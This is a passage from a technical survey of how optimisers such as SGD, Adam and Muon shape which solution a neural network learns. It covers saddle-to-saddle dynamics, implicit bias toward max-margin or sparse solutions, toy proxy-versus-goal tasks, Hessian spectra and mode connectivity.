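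p(t) = s / (1 + (s/p₀ − 1) e^(−2st/τ)),

where p₀ is the starting value. It reaches half of s at t = (τ/2s) ln(s/p₀ − 1).

If two patterns have s = 3 and s = 1, both start at 0.001, and τ = 1, the network has learned half of the stronger one at about t = 1.33 and half of the weaker one at about t = 3.45. At t = 2, it has learned 98 per cent of the stronger pattern and 5 per cent of the weaker. It is then close to a second saddle, where it would have learned only the stronger pattern, and progress slows until it begins to learn the weaker one faster. Theorists call this sequence of plateaus and rapid drops in the loss "saddle-to-saddle learning".

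The smaller the starting scale, the more separate the stages are. If both products start at 0.000001, the half-way times are 2.49 and 6.91. If they start at 0.1, the times are 0.56 and 1.10, and the two patterns grow almost together.

In this example the order has no lasting effect, because the network eventually learns both patterns completely. The order matters if training stops early, or if two features can explain the same targets, as in the coin game. The scoring program there adds cu to a move's score if the move leads right, and v if it leads towards the coin. Replacing u and v by products of two weights each puts a saddle at the origin. Relative to its size, u then grows c times as fast as v, and both stop growing when cu + v reaches 1. With c = 3 and both products starting at 0.001, u leaves the saddle first and removes the error that would have made v grow. A move that only leads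 right ends with a score of 0.993, compared with 0.9 in the version with single weights.

### Targets that build on themselves

A different measure of what a network learns first applies when the target contains products of inputs. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, considered inputs with d random coordinates, each +1 or −1, and targets that depend on only a few of them. Any such target is a sum of products of coordinates. Suppose we add these products one at a time and count the new coordinates each one introduces. The target's leap complexity is the largest of these counts when the products are added in the order that makes it as small as possible.

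| Target | New coordinates at each stage | Leap |
|---|---|---|
| z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃ | 1, 1, 1 | 1 |
| z₁ + z₁z₂z₃ | 1, 2 | 2 |
| z₁z₂z₃ | 3 | 3 |

They conjecture that SGD's computing time grows as d raised to the leap, or as d² if the leap is 1, ignoring logarithmic factors. For d = 100, and ignoring constants too, that is 10,000 operations for the first two targets and a million for the third. The product z₁z₂z₃ is harder to learn on its own than as part of the longer sum, because the shorter terms help the network find the right coordinates.

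Each leap corresponds to a saddle. When a neuron must find k new coordinates at once, the signal for each is proportional to the product of the neuron's weights on the other k − 1. Random initialisation makes these weights around 1/√d, so the signal weakens rapidly as k grows. Abbe and colleagues proved a version of the conjecture for two-layer networks with normally distributed inputs, a restricted class of targets and a modified form of SGD, but the general conjecture remains unproven.

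### The same pattern across architectures

Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, look for a common cause of staged learning. They measure a function's simplicity by the number of units an architecture needs to express it. A unit is a neuron in a fully connected layer, a kernel (a small filter that slides over an image) in a convolutional network, or an attention head in a transformer. A simpler function therefore has a lower rank in a linear network, has fewer kinks in a ReLU network, and needs fewer heads in an attention model.

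Their argument starts from the fact that a wide network contains the critical points of narrower ones. If a narrow network is at a critical point, adding a unit with zero weights or splitting a unit into copies, as Wu and colleagues did, leaves the function unchanged and the gradient at zero. Under mild conditions, the resulting points are saddles if the narrow network could not fit the data.

Gradient flow can also keep a wide network effectively narrow. Two units with identical weights receive identical gradients, so they stay identical, and in many architectures a unit whose weights are all zero stays at zero. Zhang and colleagues call each such set of weights an invariant manifold. A network that starts exactly on an invariant manifold never leaves it, but a network that starts nearby can follow it to a saddle, stay near the saddle for a while, and then leave along another manifold with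 one more effective unit.

Why a network comes close to these manifolds depends on its architecture. Linear networks do so because some correlations in the data are stronger than others. From small starting weights of size ε, all units first grow along the direction with the largest singular value, s₁. When the weights along it reach a size of about 1, those along the next direction, with singular value s₂, are still about ε^(1 − s₂/s₁). For example, if s₁ = 3, s₂ = 1 and ε = 0.001, they are about 0.01.

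In a simplified form of attention without softmax, learning happens in stages because the heads' starting weights differ by chance. A head grows faster as it gets larger, roughly following the equation dv/dt = v², where v is the head's size. If two heads follow this equation from 0.010 and 0.005, the second is still below 0.010 when the first reaches 1. Chance therefore influences which head grows first, but the heads are interchangeable, so which one grows first need not by itself change the function the network learns.

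The support for these claims varies:

| Claim | Networks | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Wide networks contain the critical points of narrower ones | Deep networks, including convolutional and attention layers | Proof |
| Gradient flow preserves effective narrowness | The same | Proof |
| The strongest direction grows first | Two layers, linear in the first-layer weights | Proof for an approximation valid near the start |
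| One unit outgrows the others | Two layers, quadratic in those weights | Derivation for a similar approximation |
| Later stages repeat the pattern of the first | Two layers | Heuristic argument and simulations |
| The same distinction predicts how stages arise within a layer | Deep networks | Conjecture and simulations |

Zhang and colleagues confirmed predictions of the theory in simulations. Adding heads to the simplified attention model shortened its plateaus because it brought the largest starting values closer together. Adding neurons to a linear network had little effect. Making all the singular values equal removed every plateau after the first in the linear network, but not in the attention model. Linear networks that started with large, low-rank weights, far from any saddle, still learned in stages.

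The account does not apply to all networks. Networks that start with large random weights generally do not learn in stages, because they start far from every manifold of low effective width. Tanh units do align early on, since tanh is almost linear near zero. But units with proportional weights do not stay proportional once tanh is no longer close to linear, so the network is not guided to the next saddle. In the straight-line fit found by Boursier and Flammarion, the network reaches a solution with one effective unit and does not go on to another stage.

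### An optimiser that avoids the saddles

If saddle points determine the order in which a network learns features, an optimiser that avoids them should learn differently from the same data. Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) tested this in *To Use or not to Use Muon*. Muon is an optimiser that developers adopted for its speed, and DeepSeek used it to train its V4 language model. It treats each layer's weights as a matrix, splits the update to that matrix into perpendicular directions, and gives them all approximately the same strength. The weights therefore move about as fast along directions where the gradient is weak as along those where it is strong.

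The theory uses a simplified version called spectral gradient descent, which equalises the strengths exactly and has no momentum (a running average of past gradients). In the two-weight problem, a and b both grow at a constant speed, so p grows as t² until it reaches s. Starting near zero, patterns with strengths 1 and 3 grow together until the weaker one is complete at t = 1, and the stronger one is complete at about t = 1.73. The path does not pass near the saddle where the network has learned only the stronger pattern. The paper credits this result to Vasudeva and colleagues and adds a similar one for simplified attention, where gradient flow learns one head at a time and the spectral version learns all heads together.

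In the coin game's scoring program with product weights, a move that only leads right scores about 0.75 when the speeds are equal, instead of 0.993. Both features now contribute to the result, but "go right" still contributes more because of its scaling.

#### Digits and pixels

In their first experiment, they trained a convolutional network with the full Muon optimiser. They lit one extra pixel in each MNIST training image, at a position that depended on the digit, so the network could classify the images by the digit's shape or by the pixel's position. To see which it used, they tested it on images without the pixel and on images with the pixel in the position for a different digit.

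The network trained with SGD relied on shape alone for much longer than the one trained with Muon. When the Muon network's accuracy on images without the pixel peaked, it was already using the pixel noticeably. On the conflicting images, the SGD network ended up following the shape more often, while the Muon network followed the pixel more often. The data and architecture were the same, so the optimiser changed which feature dominated.

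With a faint pixel, SGD reached higher peak accuracy than Muon on images without the pixel, but with a bright pixel Muon's peak was higher. This fits the theory, because SGD concentrates on whichever feature is stronger, while Muon learns some of each in both cases. SGD's concentration helps when the stronger feature is the shape and hurts when it is the pixel. Earlier work, including that of Vasudeva and colleagues, had found that SGD's preference for simple features made it worse at avoiding misleading cues, but Dragutinović and colleagues show that this depends on the data.

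The comparison is limited in two ways. First, peak accuracy is the highest accuracy reached at any point in training, and a developer could find that point only by testing on images that separate the two cues. Second, the experimenters had no independent measure of how strong each feature was. They assumed growth curves like those of the linear theory, converted them into predicted shares for shape and pixel, and found a qualitative match with the accuracies on images where the cues conflict.

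#### Unseen pairings

A second experiment avoids the need to choose when to stop training. The network has seven input sources and seven output types. Each source encodes the numbers 1 to 4 in its own way, and the task is always to map these numbers to the same four output vectors. Each source has its own encoding layer and each output type has its own decoding layer, but they all share a 64 × 64 middle layer, and the network has no nonlinearities. Training covers only 14 of the 49 pairings, two output types for each source.

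SGD and spectral gradient descent both fitted the training pairings perfectly. The network trained with SGD also gave the right outputs for the 35 pairings it had never seen, and its shared layer had an effective rank of about four, the number of dimensions the task needs. The network trained with spectral gradient descent failed on the unseen pairings, and its shared layer used many more directions. More training could not correct this, because the training error was already zero.

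A likely reason is the same competition as in the scoring program. A mapping that serves all the pairings receives a gradient from each of them, so under SGD it grows first and removes the error that would drive separate solutions. When all directions grow at the same speed, the separate solutions grow too. This is the clearest case here of two optimisers reaching the same training loss with different rules. The difference affects behaviour, unlike the different end points in the two-weight example. But the network is small and linear, and the experiment used the simplified optimiser rather than Muon itself.

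Dragutinović and colleagues found a similar difference with the full Muon optimiser in a two-layer transformer. The model had to continue sequences that count around a circle of eight numbers in steps of fixed size. After training on steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3, the model trained with SGD handled the unseen step of −2 nearly as well as the step of 2, while the one trained with Muon performed poorly on it. The SGD solution relied mainly on one attention head, while the Muon solution used both heads more equally.

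It is not known whether this happens in large language models. Dragutinović and colleagues did not test models that large, and they note that nobody yet knows how to train them stably with SGD, which rules out a direct comparison. They also tried to restore the benefits of staged learning under Muon. Presenting the training data in a planned order did not help, but training the weights in a planned order did.

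## Theory: which of many solutions gradient methods reach in solvable models

Two networks, one trained with SGD and the other with Muon, can fit the same data but learn different rules. Theorists can rarely predict which rule a large network will learn, but for a few simple models they can derive the solution that training reaches from the data, the loss, the starting weights and the optimiser.

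### Least squares and the nearest fit

Suppose a model outputs w·x, the sum of its inputs multiplied by their weights, and training minimises half the squared error. The gradient is

Σᵢ (w·xᵢ − yᵢ) xᵢ,

which is a sum of multiples of the training inputs, so every step moves the weights by such a sum. If two weight vectors both fit the data exactly, they give the same output on every training input, so their difference is perpendicular to all the inputs. It is therefore also perpendicular to the total movement from the starting weights w₀. By Pythagoras's theorem, gradient descent ends at the exact fit closest to w₀. From a start at zero, this is the fit with the smallest norm (the length of the weight vector). If the training inputs are independent and form the rows of a matrix X, the end point is

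w = w₀ + Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹(y − Xw₀).

In the coin game's scoring program, the smallest-norm fit is (c, 1)/(c² + 1), which accounts for the earlier score of 0.9 at c = 3.

SGD and momentum also move the weights by multiples of the training inputs, so they have the same bias. Mirror descent changes the bias by applying its steps to the gradient of a chosen convex function Ψ(w), called the potential, instead of to w itself. Earlier work proved that, from a suitable start, mirror descent reaches the exact fit with the smallest Ψ. Building on this, Varma and Hassibi (2025), in *Optimal Implicit Bias in Linear Regression*, derive the potential that gives the best predictions on new data under certain conditions. This potential depends on how the true weights are distributed. They also cite an experiment by Azizan and colleagues on an 11-million-weight image classifier, in which a version of mirror descent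 that favours few non-zero weights did worse than SGD, while one that penalises large individual weights did better.

### Logistic loss and the widest margin

Classifiers usually train on a loss that never reaches zero, such as the logistic loss. With labels y of +1 or −1, the logistic loss on one example is log(1 + e^(−m)), where m = y(w·x) is positive when the model classifies the example correctly. If some weights classify every training example correctly, the data are separable, and training can always lower the loss by scaling up those weights. The weights then never converge, but their direction can, and the direction alone determines how the model classifies.

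Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that after t steps the weights are

w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t),

where ŵ is the shortest vector with yᵢ(ŵ·xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every training example. The remainder ρ(t) stays bounded for almost all datasets. The direction of ŵ is the maximum-margin direction, because it places the boundary between the classes as far as possible from the nearest training example.

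This happens because the loss decays exponentially. Once the weights are large, an example contributes to the gradient in proportion to e^(−m), so an example with m = 10 contributes about 22,000 times as much as one with m = 20. Only the examples nearest the boundary keep adding to the weights, so the direction becomes a combination of those examples with positive coefficients, which is also the condition that identifies ŵ. The starting weights stay the same size while the total grows, so their influence on the direction fades. A follow-up by Nacson and colleagues showed that losses whose tails shrink only as a power of m do not lead to the maximum margin.

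Over t training steps, the loss falls as 1/t, but for almost all datasets the error in the direction falls only as 1/log t. Halving that error requires squaring the number of steps, for example from a thousand to a million.

Soudry and colleagues saw a similar pattern in a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, although their theorem does not cover that case. Between epochs 50 and 4,000, the training loss fell from 0.1 to 0.00003 and the validation error fell from 12.4 to 8.9 per cent. The validation loss rose from 0.52 to 1.18 because larger weights increase the probabilities the network assigns to its remaining wrong answers. A developer who stopped training when the validation loss began to rise would have missed the improvement in validation error.

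A wide margin can explain why a classifier does well on new examples from the same source. The survey *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) makes this argument using standard bounds that guarantee good generalisation for large-margin predictors. These bounds don't apply when a cue that was reliable in training becomes misleading.

### Four cues and two optimisers

A small invented task shows how this affects which rule a model learns. Every training input is either (1, 1, 1, 2), labeled +1, or (−1, −1, −1, −2), labeled −1. The first three entries signal the intended goal and the fourth signals a proxy, and the two always agree in training. The test input is (1, 1, 1, −2), for which the intended answer is +1 and the proxy gives −1.

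Multiplying each input by its label always gives (1, 1, 1, 2), so gradient descent starting from zero can only move the weights along this direction. On the test input, weights proportional to (1, 1, 1, 2) give an output proportional to 3 − 4 = −1, so the model follows the proxy. Both the squared loss and the logistic loss lead to this answer.

Sign descent is the equal-step rule from the coin game, which uses only the sign of each slope. Starting from zero, it learns weights proportional to (1, 1, 1, 1), which give 3 − 2 = +1 on the test input, so the model follows the intended goal. Sign descent is a simplified form of Adam, the most common optimiser for large language models. Adam divides a running average of each weight's gradient by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient. In this task, the fourth weight's gradient is always twice the others, and the division cancels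 the factor of two. Adam therefore also learns equal weights, apart from the effect of a small constant in its formula.

This advantage depends on the units of the fourth input. If its size is c instead of 2, gradient descent gives it a weight proportional to c, and the test score is 3 − c². The test score with sign descent is 3 − c.

| Size of the fourth input | Gradient descent | Sign descent |
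|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 (intended) | 2 (intended) |
| 2 | −1 (proxy) | 1 (intended) |
| 4 | −13 (proxy) | −1 (proxy) |

Sign descent can also do worse than gradient descent. If one input of size 2 signals the intended goal and three inputs of size 1 signal the proxy, gradient descent follows the intended goal and sign descent follows the proxy. Gradient descent favours a few strong cues and sign descent favours many weak ones, whichever goal the designer intended.

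Starting weights can also affect which solution training reaches, but how long their effect lasts depends on the loss. Suppose gradient descent starts at (0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0), which favours the intended goal. Under the squared loss with targets +1 and −1, it ends at about (0.26, 0.26, 0.26, 0.11), where the test score is 0.54, and more training will not change it. Under the logistic loss, the weights keep growing along (1, 1, 1, 2). The test score falls to zero at (0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 1.2), where the training loss is about 0.008, and from then on the model follows the proxy. If the starting weights are five times larger, the switch to the proxy happens only when the loss reaches about 4 × 10⁻¹¹. The effect of any finite starting weights eventually fades under the logistic loss, but a training run may stop long before then.

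### Small starting weights and sparse solutions

When each coefficient of a linear model is built from products of trained weights, the starting size of those weights affects which solution training reaches, even if the model's output starts at zero. Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, studied this in diagonal linear networks, in which each input has its own path to the output. Their model computes β·x with βᵢ = uᵢ² − vᵢ², and every uᵢ and vᵢ starts at the same value α, so every βᵢ starts at zero.

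Under gradient flow, uᵢ grows by a factor e^(kᵢ) while vᵢ shrinks by the same factor, so

βᵢ = 2α² sinh(2kᵢ).

The vector k is a sum of multiples of the training inputs, as the weights themselves are in least squares. If α is large, a small k is enough to fit the data. Since sinh(2k) is close to 2k for small k, β is also nearly a sum of multiples of the inputs, and the network reaches the smallest-norm fit. If α is small, k must be large. Sinh grows exponentially in this range, so entries of k that are modestly larger than the rest produce much larger weights. The solution is then sparse, meaning that all but a few weights are close to zero.

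Woodworth and colleagues proved that, whenever the squared loss reaches zero, the network ends at the exact fit that minimises

Q(β) = α² Σᵢ q(βᵢ/α²), with q(z) = 2 − √(4 + z²) + z arcsinh(z/2).

For large α, minimising Q amounts to minimising the sum of the squares of the weights. As α approaches zero, it amounts to minimising the sum of their absolute values. In the four-cue task with a target of 1, the formula gives these end points:

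| Starting size α | Weight on each intended cue | Weight on the proxy | Test score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.143 | 0.286 | −0.14 |
| 0.1 | 0.062 | 0.407 | −0.63 |
| 0.01 | 0.007 | 0.489 | −0.96 |

If simplicity means using few inputs, the simplest rule here is the proxy, because it is the only single input of size 2. A smaller initialisation therefore makes the model rely on it more. The same bias helps when only a few inputs, r out of d, determine the target. The sparse solution then needs a number of examples proportional to r log d to generalise well, while the smallest-norm solution needs a number proportional to d.

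Reaching the sparse limit can require extremely small starting weights. In the four-cue task, α = 0.01 is nearly enough because the proxy is twice as large as the other inputs. In a model with only two inputs, of sizes 1 and 1.1, reducing the first weight to one per cent of the second requires α of about 10⁻¹¹. Woodworth and colleagues prove that α exponentially small in the number of inputs is enough to approximate the sparse limit well in general, and argue that experiments at such scales may be infeasible. By contrast, a moderately large α closely approximates the smallest-norm fit.

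Under an exponentially decaying loss, the starting scale α again matters less in the long run. Moroshko, Woodworth and colleagues (2020) found in *Implicit Bias in Deep Linear Classification* that diagonal networks with large α first approach the smallest-norm type of solution, and can move towards the sparse type as the loss keeps falling. In a network with D layers, this change begins when the loss reaches roughly exp(−αᴰ), ignoring constants, which is about 10⁻⁹⁸ for D = 2 and α = 15. In their simulations, even at moderate starting scales, the training loss had to become extremely small before the limiting bias appeared, and at ordinary loss values neither limit described the solution well.

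### What the margin theorem allows in deeper networks

Networks of linear or ReLU layers without biases are homogeneous: multiplying all their parameters by a positive number multiplies the output by a fixed power of that number. Lyu and Li (2020) extended the margin result to such networks. In the version that Moroshko and colleagues give, if gradient flow drives an exponential loss to zero, then any direction that the parameters u approach is a stationary direction of the problem

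minimise ‖u‖ subject to yᵢ f(u, xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every training example.

A stationary direction satisfies the first-order conditions for an optimum, known as the KKT conditions. In a linear model only the maximum-margin direction satisfies them, but in a deeper network many directions can. The theorem also concerns the size of the parameters, and a small parameter vector need not produce a function that is simple in any other sense.

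In the four-cue task, the theorem can leave undetermined whether the model follows the proxy or the intended goal. If the model computes the sum of wᵢ²xᵢ, its output is homogeneous of degree two in the weights. The direction that uses only w₄ has the widest margin and follows the proxy. Any direction with w₄ = 0 that uses the other three weights is also stationary, and it follows the intended goal. Both kinds of direction satisfy the theorem's conclusion, but they disagree on the test input.

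Gradient flow keeps the intended goal only if w₄ starts at exactly zero, much as in the earlier saddle example. From any other start, w₄ eventually dominates. If the first three weights start at 1 and w₄ starts at 0.1, the model's answer on the test input changes when the training loss has fallen to e⁻⁹⁰⁰, or about 10⁻³⁹¹. Standard double-precision arithmetic cannot represent a positive number that small. Any real training run in this example would therefore end with the intended goal, even though gradient flow reaches the proxy in the limit.

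### Adam and SGD in a ReLU network

Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *The Rich and the Simple*, compared gradient descent and Adam on a classification task whose inputs form three clusters. The cluster on the left has label −1, and the two on the right, one above the other, have label +1. The best boundary between the classes is bent, but a straight vertical line also separates them fairly well.

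They proved that the two methods lead a two-layer ReLU network to different boundaries. Under gradient flow, every neuron turns to point left or right, so the network uses only the horizontal coordinate and its boundary is a straight line. Under sign descent, the neurons with positive output weights split between the upper-right and lower-right diagonals, and the boundary bends. The methods differ because the two clusters on the right pull a neuron in opposite vertical directions, which makes its vertical gradient small. Gradient descent therefore moves the neuron little vertically, while sign descent moves it as far vertically as horizontally. The proof assumes unlimited data, fixed output weights, a loss that is linear in the output, and clusters that are round and far enough apart. For Adam with momentum, they proved a similar but weaker difference on data where each cluster shrinks to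 a point.

With 5,000 training points and an ordinary logistic loss, the boundaries looked much the same as in the theory. Adam's test accuracy was only 0.32 percentage points higher, but the gap was larger when a misleading cue was available.

In one such test, a coloured patch in the corner of each image identified the class of a handwritten digit, and the experimenters swapped the colours at test time. In another, each image combined a digit that matched the label 95 per cent of the time with a photograph that always matched it. A third used artificial data in which a single input matched the label most of the time, while a complicated function of eight inputs determined it completely.

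| Test | SGD accuracy (%) | Adam accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Digits with the patch colours swapped | 66.6 | 86.0 |
| Digit and photograph, worst group | 0.8 | 14.2 |
| The same, after retraining the last layer on balanced data | 71.0 | 84.7 |
| One simple input against eight | 89.6 | 97.9 |

The worst group in the second test is the images where the digit and photograph disagree. The network trained with Adam classified only 14.2 per cent of these correctly, so it still followed the digit most of the time. Retraining only the last layer greatly raised the accuracy with both optimisers, so both networks had learned much about the photographs that their original outputs did not use.

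Vasudeva and colleagues found the same advantage for Adam on four standard benchmarks with misleading cues, two with images and two with text. They do not conclude that Adam is better in general, because a preference for simple rules can help on new data from the same source. Networks trained with Muon relied on the misleading pixel more than those trained with SGD, which supports this caution.

Adam's long-run bias also depends on the small constant, often 10⁻⁸, that it adds to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. Vasudeva and colleagues cite a result by Chenyang Zhang, Zou and Cao (2024) that, in linear models, Adam approaches the solution with the widest margin, where the size of w is measured by its largest single weight. This gives (1, 1, 1, 1) in the four-cue task. They also cite Wang and colleagues (2021), who found that RMSprop, a close relative of Adam that uses the same kind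 of constant, approaches the same kind of stationary direction as gradient descent in homogeneous networks. The constant may explain the difference. Once the gradients are much smaller than it, the division no longer equalises the steps, and Adam behaves like gradient descent with momentum. In the four-cue task, the model would then drift back towards the proxy and change its answer at a loss of around 10⁻¹⁹.

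### Solutions that no norm or penalty explains

The results for linear and diagonal models suggest a general programme of finding, for each network and optimiser, the quantity that training implicitly minimises. For products of matrices, Gunasekar and colleagues conjectured in 2017 that gradient descent on the squared loss, with infinitely small starting weights and steps, implicitly minimises the nuclear norm, which is the sum of the singular values.

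*Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms* (Razin and Cohen, 2020) gives an example in which no norm can be that quantity. A model that multiplies square matrices together must complete a 2 × 2 matrix. The data fix the top-right and bottom-left entries at 1 and the bottom-right entry at 0, leaving the top-left entry, x, free. The nuclear norm of the completed matrix is √(x² + 4), which is smallest at x = 0.

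The determinant of any exact fit is x·0 − 1·1 = −1. If the factors start balanced in size and their product has a positive determinant, gradient flow keeps the determinant positive, so the product of the diagonal entries stays larger than the product of the other two. As the loss approaches zero, the off-diagonal product approaches 1 and the bottom-right entry approaches 0, so x must grow without limit. Every norm of the matrix grows with it, although fits with small norms exist. But the matrix also gets closer to rank one, and Razin and Cohen suggest that a tendency towards low rank describes the outcome better than minimizing any norm does.

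Vardi and Shamir (2021), in *Implicit Regularization in ReLU Networks with the Square Loss*, proved a broader negative result. Even for a single ReLU neuron, no nontrivial function of the parameters exactly describes which solution gradient flow selects, although an approximate description exists.

An example shows how a ReLU can cause this. Suppose a neuron computes max(0, w·x) and has three training examples: (3, 0, 0) with target 3, (0, 1, 0) with target 1, and c(1, −2, 1) with target 0, for some positive c. Whatever the value of c, the neuron fits them exactly when w₁ = w₂ = 1 and w₃ is at most 1. If all the weights start just above zero, w₁ grows faster than w₂, so the neuron soon becomes active on the third example, and training on that example lowers w₃. Once w₂ has grown enough, the neuron becomes inactive on the third example and w₃ stops changing. How far w₃ falls depends on c (it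 hardly moves if c is tiny), so different values of c lead to different solutions from the same set. Minimizing a fixed function of w over that set would give the same solution for every c, so predicting the end point requires information about the path.

### The one-dimensional coin task

An open mathematical problem uses the one-dimensional coin game that Levine described in September 2026. The coin is placed at random in a fraction ε of the training episodes and at the right-hand end in the rest. The problem is to find a formula for the probability, over random starting weights, that a trained two-layer network goes right in a chosen state where the coin is elsewhere. The formula should depend on ε, the network's width and the way the input encodes the game.

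Levine's result for linear policies, that the encoding determines which solution training reaches, also holds in the four-cue task under the logistic loss. In that task, a few counterexamples can change the direction the weights converge to. If one training example in a thousand is (1, 1, 1, −2) with label +1, the maximum-margin direction is (1, 1, 1, 0), which ignores the proxy. Under gradient flow, the proxy's weight levels off at about 1.7 while the other three keep growing. The counterexample's rarity affects that level and how long the proxy dominates, but not the final direction.

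The standard theories of infinitely wide networks give the linear answer when their convergence assumptions hold. At finite width, the problem is open for every value of ε, including zero, even with two hidden neurons. Lyu and Li's theorem narrows the possible end points if such a network has no biases and its loss goes to zero. Several stationary directions may still remain, and the random starting weights can influence which one training approaches.

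## Measurements on trained networks: what the loss looks like and which assumptions hold

The end points derived for solvable models depend on assumptions such as very small steps, a loss that reaches zero and no weight decay (a rule that shrinks every weight slightly at each step). Practical training rarely meets all of them. Measurements on trained networks help show which assumptions fail. They also show how the loss behaves along the few lines and directions that experimenters can examine.

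### The loss along a straight line

In *Qualitatively Characterizing Neural Network Optimization Problems*, Goodfellow, Vinyals and Saxe (2014) computed the loss along the straight line (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ₁ from a network's starting weights θ₀ to its final weights θ₁. In most of the seven models they examined, the loss fell smoothly all the way. One exception was a convolutional network with a low, wide barrier near the start. Another was a generative model whose line crossed a second, poor minimum, which SGD had gone around. They concluded that SGD succeeds because "these tasks are relatively easy to optimize".

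The two-weight example behaves the same way. On the line from (0.1, 0.1) to (1, 1), the weights are (t, t) and the loss, ½(t² − 1)², falls throughout. The line between the minima (1, 1) and (−1, −1) crosses the saddle at the origin, where the loss is ½. Goodfellow and colleagues also found barriers between networks trained from different random seeds. They thought these networks had left the saddle at the origin in different directions and did not differ fundamentally in quality.

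Training may have met obstacles even when the profile is smooth, because SGD does not follow the line. Lucas, Bae and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Monotonic Linear Interpolation in Neural Network Loss Landscapes*, found that lines from unrelated random starts to the same solution had similar profiles, so the profile is weak evidence about the route SGD took. They also proved that, under the squared loss, the loss falls all the way along the line if the curve traced by the network's outputs turns by less than 90 degrees in total.

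Large learning rates, Adam and batch normalisation often produced bumps in the profile. All three move the weights further from their starting values. Batch normalisation rescales each neuron's activity to a standard mean and spread over the current batch of examples. Among two-layer image classifiers trained with SGD, none had a bump at learning rates up to 0.03, but 71 per cent did at a learning rate of 1. The networks with bumps still trained without difficulty, and Lucas and colleagues found no clear link between the profile and performance on new data. Vlaar and Frankle (2021), in *What Can Linear Interpolation of Neural Network Loss Landscapes Tell Us?*, varied the data, initialisation, optimiser and architecture, and also found that the profile's shape did not indicate test accuracy.

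### Curvature near the end of training

Ghorbani, Krishnan and Xiao (2019), in *An Investigation into Neural Net Optimization via Hessian Eigenvalue Density*, computed every Hessian eigenvalue exactly for a network small enough to allow it, with 15,910 parameters and trained on 1,000 MNIST digits. Most eigenvalues were close to zero, with the main mass between about −0.2 and 0.4 and a few outliers reaching up to about 10. *Power-law escape rate of SGD* (2021) describes a similar pattern for an approximate Hessian with 7,861 eigenvalues, where about ten stood out and the largest was 95.6.

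The squared loss on a single example shows where the two groups could come from. If f is the network's output and y the target, the Hessian is

∇f ∇fᵀ + (f − y) ∇²f.

The first part has no negative eigenvalues. The second depends on the remaining error and on how strongly the output curves as the weights change. Fort and Ganguli (2019), in *Emergent properties of the local geometry of neural loss landscapes*, report that earlier studies found that the first part alone resembles the outliers and the second resembles the mass of eigenvalues near zero. In the two-weight example, only the second part is present at the saddle. At its minima the error is zero, so only the first part remains, and the sharpness is that part's non-zero eigenvalue, a² + b².

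Many eigenvalues are near zero, as Dauphin and colleagues had also seen. This makes critical points hard to locate, because Newton's method divides by the eigenvalues.

### Searches that stop in the wrong place

The function x³/3 + x has no critical point, since its slope is x² + 1. The slope is smallest at x = 0, where the second derivative is zero. A search that tries to reduce the slope can therefore stop at x = 0, although the slope there is 1. In *Critical Point-Finding Methods Reveal Gradient-Flat Regions of Deep Network Losses*, Frye, Simon and colleagues (2020) call such points gradient-flat. In many dimensions, a point is gradient-flat if the Hessian maps the gradient to zero, so that a small step along the gradient leaves the gradient almost unchanged.

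Of 100 searches on a small network that compressed and reconstructed MNIST digits, shrunk to 4 × 4 pixels, only 14 per cent ended at likely critical points. Another 28 per cent ended in gradient-flat regions, and the rest at neither. In a check on a linear network, whose critical points are known exactly, the same method recovered the correct relation between loss and index. Accepting points with larger gradients gave the wrong relation even for the linear network.

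The results of Frye and colleagues weaken the evidence of Dauphin and colleagues for a link between loss and index. The points Frye and colleagues found that were most gradient-flat showed almost the same rising curve, although most of them were not critical points. The likely critical points did not follow that curve. They had a low index and the same loss as a network with all weights at zero. Dauphin and colleagues did not report how small a gradient had to be for a point to count, so we cannot tell from their paper which kind of point they found. The theorems about random fields are unaffected, but the measurements no longer give good reason to apply them to networks.

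### Low-loss paths and reordered neurons

A curved path of low loss can still connect two minima when the loss rises along the straight line between them. In 2018, two groups cited by Lucas and colleagues (Draxler et al. and Garipov et al.) connected separately trained networks by paths of low loss.

The function |x| = max(0, x) + max(0, −x) shows how such paths can arise. One ReLU network can compute it using its first neuron for max(0, x) and its second for max(0, −x), and another can compute it with the two neurons swapped. Halfway along the straight line between their weights, both neurons have an input weight of zero, so the output is zero for every x.

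With a spare third neuron, two neurons can exchange roles while the loss stays at zero. The spare neuron copies the first neuron's input weight and gradually replaces its output. The first neuron then contributes nothing to the output, so its input weight can change freely to match the second's, and it can replace the second neuron in the same way. The second neuron then replaces the spare, which completes the exchange. Without the spare neuron, the exchange is impossible at zero loss, because one neuron's input weight would have to change to the other's while no other neuron supplied its output.

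A simpler remedy is to renumber the neurons of one network, which does not change its function. In this example, doing so makes the two networks identical. A layer of 64 neurons has about 10⁸⁹ orderings, so practical methods look for a good match instead of trying them all. *Going Beyond Linear Mode Connectivity* (2023) describes one such method, Git Re-Basin, which matches neurons by their weights or their activity. After Git Re-Basin matched the neurons of two independently trained ResNets, a common type of image classifier, performance on CIFAR-10 stayed nearly constant along the straight line between their weights.

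The existing evidence concerns pairs of networks, as Sharma, Kwok and Denton (2024) point out in *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation*, so it does not show that all trained networks lie in one valley after their neurons are renumbered. A network may need one ordering of its neurons to connect with a second network and a different ordering to connect with a third. However, they found that barriers among three networks shrink as width increases.

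*Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) proves that all minima are connected, up to reordering of neurons, in linear networks with square, invertible weight matrices and at least two neurons per layer. The sign of a determinant would otherwise separate the minima, but swapping two neurons reverses that sign. The two-weight example has only one hidden neuron, so there is nothing to reorder, and its minima ab = 1 form two separate branches.

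This geometry does not determine which rule a network has learned. In the coin game's scoring program, a straight line of zero loss connects two different rules, pure "go right" and pure "go to the coin". The two networks for |x| behave identically but have a loss barrier between them.

### Steps that are not small

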